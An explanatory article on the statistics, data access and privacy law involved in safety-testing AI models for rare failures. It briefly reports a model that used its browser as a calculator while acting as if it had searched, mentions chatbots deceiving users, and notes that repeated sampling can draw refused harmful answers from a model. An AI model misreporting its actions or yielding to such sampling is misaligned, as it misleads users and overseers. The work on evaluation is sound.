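# How much data safety testers need to find rare AI failures

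## Kinds of test data, kinds of access and what makes a failure rare

Safety testing means finding out how an AI model may harm people, before its release and often again afterward. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model might give a stranger instructions for making a poison gas, or deceive the person it is working for. Developers run many of the tests themselves. Government institutes and independent evaluators run others, usually with less to work with. All of them need data, and much of it is sensitive. Privacy law restricts its exposure, and business customers and developers want tests to expose as little of it as possible. Limiting the data makes very rare failures harder to find, because a small test will usually miss them.

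Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses this case to show the limits of its own method. A test of one million conversations would probably miss the failure, with only about a 10% chance of showing it, yet at a billion conversations a day the failure would occur about 100 times a day. A billion is a round number but a plausible one. OpenAI put ChatGPT's active users at 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), contrasts the billions of queries that deployed models process daily with test sets of hundreds to thousands. To have an even chance of seeing the failure once, a tester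 would need about seven million conversations, each of them someone's private exchange if the conversations are real.

### Four meanings of "data access"

People who disagree about how much data testers should get often mean different things by "data". They may mean records of real users, hazardous test material, the model itself, or information about the model. Different parties hold these kinds of data, and whom a leak would hurt depends on the kind.

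Records of real users are the conversations, files and logged actions that people produce when they use a system. The company that runs the service holds them, and a business that builds someone else's model into its own product may hold logs too. A leak exposes the users and anyone they wrote about, such as a patient whose doctor pasted in a letter. Developers also face limits on how they use these records. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers and traffic from the API (the interface other software uses to call the model), and an automatic process removed identifying details before the analysis. Outsiders have much less access. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that laboratories usually cannot share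 private conversations with academics or safety organisations, so the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour often stays with the company that built it.

To check whether a model could help with severe harm, evaluators need hazardous test material: expert questions about pathogens or malware, the correct answers, and the model's replies. Specialist evaluators, government institutes and developers each hold some of it, and a leak endangers the public. The textbook section *Limitations* points out that the test itself may produce dangerous text, because the tester has to push the model to its best performance at designing a pathogen or writing malware. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, add that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. The evaluator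 may also want to keep test data from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise that they will not train on an evaluator's test data, and once a model has trained on the questions, later results are hard to trust.

Access to the model means the ability to run it, and perhaps to inspect or alter it. The developer controls this access, except for open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. If someone stole a closed model's parameters, the developer would lose a valuable asset, and the thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the public also has an interest in preventing theft.

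Information about the model is everything else that helps an evaluator interpret a result, including training data, earlier test results, incident reports and the minutes of the meeting where the release was decided. Again, the developer holds nearly all of it. Publishing it could reveal trade secrets to competitors, and detailed security documents would help attackers. This category overlaps with user records, since the logs of a deployed system may contain what users typed. Training data may also contain personal details of people who never used the system. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, evaluators rarely if ever received training data or even basic documentation of how a developer had trained and deployed a model.

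Having one of these kinds of access does not mean having the others. An evaluator could inspect every parameter of a model without seeing any user conversations, and an analyst at a bank could read thousands of employees' chats with a model while knowing nothing about the model itself.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer), the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a text). White-box access covers all the internals, including every activation, the architecture, and the weights, which are the learned parameters. *Black-Box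 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses these terms and adds "outside-the-box" access for contextual information, which is roughly what the previous paragraphs called information about the model.

Papers define these kinds of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* counts fine-tuning (further training on examples the evaluator chooses) as a white-box method, while Brundage and colleagues class it as outside-the-box access, alongside source code and training data. White-box access typically leaves out the training data in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) but includes it in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). *AI Forensics* also uses "grey-box" differently, to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool-use records but not the model's internals. A company that deploys another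 firm's model typically has this kind of access. Under this definition, a grey-box investigator may see many user records but none of the model's internals, while under the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* the reverse could be true. An agreement that grants "grey-box access" therefore leaves unclear what the evaluator will get unless it lists the items.

The amount of black-box access also varies, and it can determine whether a test for rare failures is feasible. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who face very low query limits, and developers who update a model during a test and so invalidate the earlier results. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks. At 10,000 queries a day, a test of one million queries would take 100 days.

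### Failure rate, exposure and the population of uses

The failure rate, *p*, is the probability that one use of a system, drawn from a stated population of uses, ends in the failure. Exposure, *N*, is the number of times people will use the system after its release. The expected number of failures is *p* times *N*. In the opening example, *p* is one in 10 million and *N* is a billion a day, which gives 100 failures a day.

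The chance that a test of *n* independent uses shows at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−*pn*). For a test of one million conversations, *pn* is 0.1, so the chance is 9.5%, which the example rounded to "about 10%".

Whether a failure rate is low enough to ignore depends on how often the model is used. At the same one-in-10-million rate, a hospital that uses a model 50,000 times a year should expect one failure in 200 years, while the operator of the chatbot with a billion daily conversations should expect one about every 15 minutes. For testing purposes, a failure is rare if it happens so seldom per use that a test of ordinary size will probably not show it, even though it may happen every day across all uses.

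A failure rate also depends on its unit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, says that in those experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The example above counts conversations instead. If a conversation contains ten replies, and each fails independently with a probability of one in 10 million, about one conversation in a million contains a failure. For software agents, which may take hundreds of actions on one task, the choice of unit changes the figure even more.

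Test data can also leave out some users and some uses. Williams and colleagues analysed conversations from consumers who had left data sharing on, and technical limits forced them to drop every conversation with an attached file. They say their rates best represent this filtered traffic. A failure that occurs mostly when a model reads a long contract could be several times as common among business users, and researchers could not detect the difference from this data.

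Jones and colleagues treat test queries as draws from one distribution and queries after release as draws from another. They distinguish two ways in which a test that finds no failures can mislead. The distributions may differ, so that users ask for things the testers never tried, or they may be identical and the test too small. More data from the same source helps only with the second problem.

### Whether a failure exists and how often it occurs

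One bad output proves that a failure exists, however contrived the input was. To estimate how often the failure occurs, a tester needs a sample that resembles real use, or some way to correct for the difference. Many safety tests consist of prompts chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. If a model fails on 5% of such prompts, that rate depends on how the prompts were chosen, and the rate in ordinary use could be almost anything.

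Depending on the harm, a tester needs to know either whether a failure will happen at all or how often it will happen. Jones and colleagues first ask whether even one output after release will show the behaviour, such as workable instructions for making chlorine gas, because for the gravest risks a single failure can be catastrophic. Other failures do their damage by repetition. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 developed a behaviour that the company named calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. One instance is trivial, so a developer wants to know how often it happens and whether the next model will do it more or less.

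*Limitations* observes that a test can confirm that a model behaves in some way but cannot conclusively show that it never will. A careful claim of absence therefore includes a rate below which the behaviour could still occur. Before looking at the production results, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above roughly 0.003%, or three in 100,000. That is strict by the field's standards, but a behaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies.

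### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is how often the model does it under given conditions. For example, a model that can write working malware but refuses nearly every request for it has the capability but a low propensity.

Capabilities and propensities call for different tests, and even for different versions of the model. Someone measuring a capability wants the model's best performance, and refusals get in the way. Brundage and colleagues therefore say an evaluator may need "helpful-only" variants, which have minimal safeguards. To measure a propensity, a tester needs the version that the public will use, with every safeguard switched on. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, but *Limitations* rules it out for tests of dangerous propensities, presumably because further training changes the tendency that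 the tester wants to measure.

A model's failure to show a capability is weak evidence that it lacks that capability. GPT-4 at first appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft, but it played effectively once researchers built suitable software around it.

The distinction between capability and propensity is less clear at low rates. Jones and colleagues found that a tester can sometimes get useful instructions from a model that usually refuses a query by repeatedly sampling new answers to it. A model that complies once in 10,000 attempts has the capability, and its low propensity to comply gives little protection against a user who automates the requests.

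Tests of capability and tests of propensity also require different data. An evaluator testing whether a model can help design a pathogen needs expert questions and a version of the model that does not refuse, but few or no user records. An evaluator measuring how often a chatbot deceives its users needs many realistic conversations and no hazardous material.

### Four positions

People take four positions on how testers should deal with rare failures, and few hold only one. OpenAI, for instance, calls its large-sample method a complement to red teaming (the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail).

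Data protection authorities and privacy-minded business customers typically say testers should take no more personal data than a stated purpose requires, a rule called data minimisation. Measurement teams at AI developers, such as Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, favour large samples that represent real use. Red teamers, including specialist firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, want testers to search for failures rather than wait for them to appear in a sample. Many academics and outside auditors, including Brundage and colleagues, want evaluators to examine the model and the company behind it more closely, under secure conditions.

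## The case for giving testers as little data as possible

Supporters of data minimisation want a tester to start with no personal data and to justify each addition. Much of their case concerns the copies that testing creates. A company that tests a model on real conversations has to copy them out of the system that serves users, and may then pass them to contractors or an outside evaluator. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in its AI guidance that large sets of training and test data become hard to track as teams copy them out of their original setting and store them in many formats and places, sometimes with other companies. It tells organisations to log every movement of the data, delete intermediate files and, in riskier cases, remove identifying details before sharing anything.

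If each copy of the data has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 copies leaks is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The number of records determines how many people a leak exposes. A tester can therefore reduce the risk by taking fewer records, which makes rare failures harder to find, or by letting fewer people and machines hold them, which doesn't have to.

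Security engineers call this kind of limit least privilege, which means that each person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Participants at a privacy workshop in Dublin proposed applying it to AI agents, in a report that OpenAI (2026) published but did not endorse. When an employee asks an agent about company data, the agent's query would run with that employee's permissions, so it could not fetch records the employee is not allowed to see. A testing team could similarly have a program scan every conversation and show a human reviewer only the few it flags.

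Supporters of minimisation also object to collecting data just in case. Any test can miss a failure that is rare enough, so someone can always ask for ten times as many conversations, and then ten times more. Under the ICO's general guidance, organisations must not collect personal data on the off-chance that it will be useful, but they may hold data for a foreseeable event that may never happen. The ICO gives the example of an employer that records the blood groups of staff who do hazardous work, in case of an accident. Recording those of office staff would probably be excessive.

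A rare AI failure is also a foreseeable event that may never happen. But while the employer knows which workers face the hazard, a tester seldom knows in advance which conversations will contain the failure. The tester can instead set the lowest failure rate that the test has to detect. That rate determines the sample size, and therefore when to stop collecting data.

Another reason to limit testers' data is that people may not have agreed to share it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce wants an answer and may not expect an evaluator to read the question. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (2016), which advises the US government on health data, pointed out that people care about how much of their information is shared as well as whether it is shared. Business customers write their limits into contracts. Some insist on zero data retention, under which the provider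 keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request, a practice that became contentious in 2026. Respecting such limits leaves gaps in the tests. For example, OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations did not include enterprise customers.

Leaked test material, such as expert questions about pathogens, can do harm, and so can access to the model. A model may expose information about people in its training data. The ICO describes an attack on face recognition in which researchers sent a system many artificial images and used its outputs to reconstruct faces it had learned. Human reviewers matched the results to the right people with 95% accuracy. The researchers needed only the ability to query the system, and someone who has the whole model can learn more. These dangers are a reason to trust fewer people with the material, but they have little bearing on how many questions a test should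 contain.

### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, makes data minimisation a legal duty. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of processing. British law uses the same words. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes "relevant" to mean that the data are rationally linked to the stated purpose, and "limited" to mean that the organisation holds no more than the purpose needs. "Adequate" sets a minimum, because the data must be sufficient to fulfil the purpose properly, and the ICO tells organisations not to process personal data that are insufficient for it.

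The principle doesn't specify a number, so the right amount of data depends on the purpose. A company might take 2,000 real conversations to test a new chatbot. If it wants to know whether the new model's answers are longer on average than the old one's, 2,000 is probably plenty, and 300,000 would be hard to defend. But if it wants to know whether a dangerous failure occurs as often as once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 2,000 would have only a 2% chance of including a failure that common, while about 300,000 would have a 95% chance. With the smaller sample, the company would have gone through 2,000 people's conversations with almost no benefit. Medical ethicists make a similar complaint about studies that are too small to answer the research question.

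Both sides can therefore appeal to Article 5(1)(c). They disagree about which purposes a test may have and what data those purposes need. Supporters of minimisation can fairly object that a tester could justify keeping any amount of data by writing a broad enough purpose, such as "to find every failure, however rare". The GDPR offers some protection against this, since Article 5(1)(b) requires purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate, and Article 5(2) makes the organisation responsible for showing that it complies.

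They can also ask whether the test needs personal data at all. Ireland's Data Protection Commission advises organisations to process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve their purpose without it. A tester who wants 300,000 real conversations would have to explain why invented ones or a deliberate search for failures would not be enough. That would be very hard when testing for a dangerous capability, but easier when estimating how often a chatbot deceives its actual users.

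The law allows more reuse of data than one would expect from the argument from consent. Article 5(1)(b) forbids organisations to reuse data in ways incompatible with the original purpose, but it treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if the organisation applies safeguards. Estimating a failure rate is a statistical exercise, though a regulator might not accept every product test as research or statistics. The article also covers only personal data, so it doesn't limit how many invented prompts a tester may send to a model.

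### "Minimum necessary" in US health care

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) has a similar rule for health records. The Department of Health and Human Services explains in *Minimum Necessary Requirement* that hospitals, insurers and other organisations under the rule must take reasonable steps to limit the health information they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose. A hospital has to identify which staff need access, to what kinds of information and on what conditions. It may use a patient's entire record only if it has specifically justified doing so. The rule has six exceptions, including when a doctor requests records to treat a patient and when the patient has authorised the use, but none is for testing software.

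Testers still have ways to get data. A hospital may accept a researcher's word that a request is the minimum necessary if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances and the researcher has the right documents from an ethics or privacy board. This lets the researcher, who knows what the study needs, propose the amount, while an independent board reviews the plan. The hospital can still decide that less data is enough.

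eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* also describes two reduced forms of the data. The first is de-identified data, which a hospital can produce by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including all dates more precise than the year, or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The second, a "limited data set", omits 16 kinds of direct identifier but may keep exact dates, towns and postal codes. A hospital may share it for research, public health or health care operations if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone. Someone studying whether an AI system overlooks a rare drug reaction could then see when the patient took the drug and fell ill, without seeing a name.

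Both forms suit tables better than free text, because a letter that describes an unusual illness may identify the patient even without a name. HIPAA also generally does not cover what people tell consumer chatbots about their health, because the chatbot company is neither a health care provider nor an insurer.

### The exception for bias testing

European lawmakers have expressly allowed the use of highly sensitive data to test whether an AI system fails more often for some groups of people than for others. For example, a voice assistant that misunderstands 1% of requests overall might misunderstand 0.8% of requests from most users and 21% of requests from a small ethnic group that makes up 1% of its traffic. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, and testers can't calculate the two rates without knowing, or at least estimating, which requests came from which group.

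AI auditors writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describe clients whose lawyers and data scientists were deadlocked over this problem. The companies had avoided collecting race or ethnicity data to protect privacy, and then could not test for bias. Some had minimised their data so much that they could not tell whether their model was accurate at all. The auditors have a financial interest in this argument because they are paid to run such tests, but the arithmetic supports it.

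They also say that a company can ask a sample of customers for the information, buy it, or infer ethnicity from surnames and postal codes, a method the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has endorsed. These workarounds weaken the strongest version of the auditors' argument, since a company can run a test without holding data on everyone's ethnicity. But inference puts some people in the wrong group, and buying the data raises the privacy concerns the company hoped to avoid.

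The EU's first answer was Article 10(5) of its AI Act, which let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, process what the GDPR calls special categories of data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) examined the provision as a case of non-discrimination law clashing with data protection law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and inserted a new Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

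Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data, exceptionally, to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider sets technical limits on reuse and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
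- Only authorised people bound to confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Unlike the old article, the new one also lets deployers (the organisations that use a system) and providers of other AI systems and models use such data, on the same conditions. The bias they look for must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The legislators reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that it also arises in systems outside the high-risk class. These organisations are allowed to test for bias but are not required to. High-risk providers will have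 to look for it under the EU AI Act's *Article 10*, starting in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

The European Commission had proposed to require only that the processing be necessary, but the Council and Parliament raised the standard to strict necessity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had asked for the stricter standard in January, the National Law Review reported.

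European lawmakers thus accept that a test can justify using even the most sensitive data, if the tester has a recognised purpose and can show that nothing else will serve it. This permission does not cover rare failures in general. A tester measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders would need conversations full of health data and another legal ground for using them, such as explicit consent. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties also keeps the data from outside evaluators, so a company would have to test its own system for bias.

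### Shorter benchmarks and the failures they drop

Cost is another reason to test with less data. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running today's safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule) in full takes about 100,000 model responses. Using fewer prompts saves money and lets small laboratories and independent evaluators test more often. Most benchmark prompts contain no personal data, so cutting them doesn't protect anyone's privacy. But if the prompts come from user records or contain hazardous questions, a shorter test also exposes less of that material.

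Spagliardi and colleagues chose prompts with item response theory, a method from human exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each prompt a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability of a safe response is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

and the prompt provides *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) units of information about the model's ability. The quantity *P*(1 − *P*) is largest, at 0.25, when the model is equally likely to pass or fail.

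Small tests can be very good for comparing models. Spagliardi and colleagues picked the most informative prompts for each model and closely reproduced full benchmarks' rankings of the models, with a rank correlation above 0.90. They needed at least 80% fewer responses on every benchmark where that correlation was attainable, and 99.9% fewer on one. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. Tests of 40 prompts per benchmark could also distinguish 99.5% of the model pairs compared, which would help an evaluator who suspects that a company has quietly replaced its model.

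The same formula steers a test away from rare failures. If a model fails a prompt once in 2,000 attempts, *P*(1 − *P*) is about 0.0005, one five-hundredth of the maximum, so the method will nearly always select another prompt. Both teams also discarded prompts on which the models all behaved alike. Those prompts cannot help rank the models already tested, but a later model might be the first to fail one of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one response to each prompt, at a setting that makes the model produce its most likely words. Even the full benchmark would probably have missed a failure that appears in one answer out of a thousand. They caution that a shortened test can reproduce a benchmark's results without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in actual use.

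A randomly selected subset can estimate a model's score accurately and still miss every failure. If a model fails 5 of 10,000 prompts, it scores 99.95% on the full set. A random 1% subset, or 100 prompts, has about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of missing all five failures. When it does, the model scores 100% on the subset, only 0.05 percentage points above its full score. A 10% subset still misses all five 59% of the time, and a 20% subset misses them 33% of the time.

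Most recent studies of smaller prompt sets have measured scores or rankings, not rare failures. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a subset of 40 tasks required 17% of the usual runs and kept the models in nearly the same order, but individual scores moved by as much as 11 points. Random selection did worse on coding agents in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026). When 5% of the tests were drawn at random, the largest error in a score was about 20% in a typical draw and 47% in the worst. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) warns that heavy pruning may remove rare but important cases, which matters most in safety tests.

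Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) did count the failures that a smaller test set kept. For *MemRiskBench*, they wrote 120 scripted episodes to test whether AI agents misuse what they have stored in memory, for example by revealing one user's information to another. They ran five small models on all 120, then compared ways of choosing a subset of 24. Random subsets kept 20% of the failures, as expected for a fifth of the episodes. The best methods, including one the team designed to preserve risks, kept 32%, even though their subsets ranked the models almost exactly as the full set did.

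The models in this experiment failed about a third of all runs, so failures were far from rare. If failures were rare, the method Jiang and colleagues designed would have less information for choosing episodes. It favours episodes on which earlier models differed, which requires running the full benchmark on those models first, and a failure that none of them showed would not count towards keeping an episode.

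## The case for large samples and the arithmetic behind it

Supporters of large samples worry about the failures that a short test misses. If testers run a model on enough realistic uses, drawn at random, they can find a failure without having guessed beforehand what it would look like. Benchmark designers have to make that guess, and red teams do too, to some extent. When a large sample shows no failure, testers can still calculate how common the failure might be.

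Experience with ordinary software suggests that many rare failures exist. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A customer with one machine would almost never encounter a particular one of these faults, but across 5,000 machines each fault would cause an error about once a year.

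### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent uses and none of them fails. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the luckier the tester must have been, and by convention statisticians stop believing in the luck when its chance falls below 5%. The highest rate still compatible with the result therefore satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

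Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* When some surgeons later reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that zero complications in *n* patients still leaves a maximum risk of 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

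| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

Lowering the limit tenfold always takes ten times as many trials. The limit for 100,000 trials is 0.003%, the same rate Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used in their advance prediction about new kinds of misaligned behaviour.

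The same equation gives the sample a tester needs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, *n* must be about 3/*p*, which is 300,000 uses for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 and 30 million for one that occurs once in 10 million. An even chance takes 0.7/*p* and a 99% chance takes 4.6/*p*. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, notes that most fields use 95% or 99%, but the car industry sometimes accepts 50% when it tests components. Accepting 50% cuts the sample to less than a sixth of what 99% would require.

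Seeing a failure once leaves its rate very uncertain. By Kalra and Paddock's formulas, a tester has to observe about 96 failures to estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, that takes about 9.6 million conversations. Developers would need about 12 million conversations to have an 80% chance of showing that a new model's failure rate is 20% lower than a known rate of one in 100,000. That is about 40 times as many as they would need to see the failure once.

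Statistical software may report an upper limit of about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*. An ordinary 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, but when a test finds no failures, the interval's lower end is zero and the true rate can't be below it. The interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains.

The limit from the rule of three is also a worst case. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate when no events have occurred, which is 7.5 times lower. In one of their examples, a hospital with a complication rate of 0.4% changes how it checks feeding tube placement and then has no complications in 125 cases. The rule of three gives a maximum of 2.4%, and their formula gives 0.32%, which they read as an improvement. That reading is generous, because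 if the new procedure had changed nothing, the hospital would still have had about a 60% chance of seeing 125 cases without a complication. The lower figure may be useful for ranking options, but it's a poor basis for deciding that a dangerous failure is rare enough.

Quigley and colleagues have a stronger argument when they warn that combining several worst cases makes the total too pessimistic. Suppose a test of 100,000 conversations shows none of ten kinds of failure. Adding the ten upper limits of 0.003% gives 0.03%, which is ten times too high. "Any of the ten" is also an event that did not happen in 100,000 trials, so its upper limit is 0.003% too.

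### Repeated prompts and unrepresentative tests

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Many safety tests break this assumption by running the same prompt several times, or by taking several conversations from one user. Survey statisticians correct for such groups with an effective sample size:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. A tester who runs 1,000 prompts ten times each has 10,000 results. If *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the results count as about 1,800 independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.17%.

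Testers can't estimate *r* from a clean test, because every result is the same. They have to take a value from a more common failure and hope the rare one behaves similarly. The cautious alternative is to count only the 1,000 different prompts, which gives a limit of 0.3%.

No formula can correct for a test sample that differs from real use, such as OpenAI's sample, which had no attached files. If 5% of real conversations include a file and the model fails in one of every 1,000 of these, the true failure rate across all conversations is at least 0.005%. But a test of 100,000 conversations without files that found no failures would give an upper limit of 0.003%, which is below the true rate.

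Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary programs, whose reliability varies considerably from one user to another. They add that nobody knew how to test a program in one setting and predict its reliability in another. Driverless cars are a recent example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis. Across four cities the robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

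Clean trials are also weaker evidence once the developer changes the system. A fix may remove one fault and introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A tester who pools trials from before and after a fix is assuming that the fix introduced no new fault.

### False alarms

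The arithmetic so far depends on testers recognising a failure when it happens. No one can read a million conversations, so testers use a grader, usually another AI model, to label each output as a failure or not. When failures are rare, even a very good grader will be wrong about most of the outputs it flags.

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million will contain about 10 real failures. A grader that catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless conversations will produce about 1,000 false alarms. About 1% of the roughly 1,010 flagged conversations will be real failures.

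The tester can't detect the 10 real failures by subtracting the expected 1,000 false alarms from the total, because chance alone would typically move the number of false alarms up or down by about 32. Someone has to read all 1,010 flagged conversations, which takes about 34 hours at two minutes each. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 30 million would produce some 30,000 flags, of which about three would be real cases. Reading them all would take roughly six months of full-time work.

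This weakens the compromise in which a program scans every conversation and people read only the few it flags. The compromise still protects most users, since reviewers would see about 0.1% of the sample. But about 1,000 of the 1,010 conversations they open would contain no failure, and the rarer the failure, the more such conversations they have to open for each real case. If a contract or privacy rule bars testers from reading any content, they learn only that the failure rate is probably between zero and about one in 1,000.

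If a better grader raised a false alarm only once in 100,000 harmless conversations, about half of its flags would be real. But showing that a grader is that good is itself a rare-event problem. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. Running a second grader over the first one's flags also helps, but less than it appears to if both tend to misjudge the same conversations.

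Failures that the grader misses are harder to deal with because they don't appear in the results. If the grader catches only a share *s* of real failures, a clean result supports a limit of 3/(*sn*), so missing half of them doubles the limit. To estimate *s*, the tester can plant known failures in the sample and count how many the grader finds, but can't plant failures that nobody has thought of yet.

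The statistician James Smith encountered this arithmetic as a parent when his newborn daughter Casey became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, which Smith wrote with Winkler and Fryback, estimated that the test gave a false positive once in 14,000 healthy babies, and calculated a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder. Assuming that the test never gave false positives, because none had been recorded, would have put that chance at 100%. The rule of three's worst-case false positive rate, 3/13,000, is meant to be cautious about the test, but it would have given the lowest estimate of Casey's risk, below 2%.

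### How far prior knowledge can replace data

The estimate of one in 14,000 combined the 13,000 results with what medical experts already knew about the test. Bayesian statisticians routinely do this by describing what they already know as a probability distribution over the failure rate, called a prior, and then updating it with the results. The usual prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which works roughly as if the tester had already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* more trials without a failure, *b* becomes *b* + *n*, and the average estimate falls from *a*/(*a* + *b*) to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

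A good prior can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Winkler and colleagues revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which radiologists switch to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the new agent's rate is 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. But doctors might reasonably expect the new agent to resemble the old one, and think it 95% likely that its rate is below 0.75%. With a prior that fits those beliefs, the same 167 patients give a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. Reaching that limit with the rule of three would take about 2,700 patients with no serious reactions.

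Testers who want a neutral prior still have to choose among several. Winkler and colleagues tried several priors that statisticians regard as uninformative, and the upper limit calculated from the 167 patients ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. These priors also treat the failure rate as equally likely to be above or below 50%, which no one would believe of a contrast agent or of a chatbot that a company is about to release.

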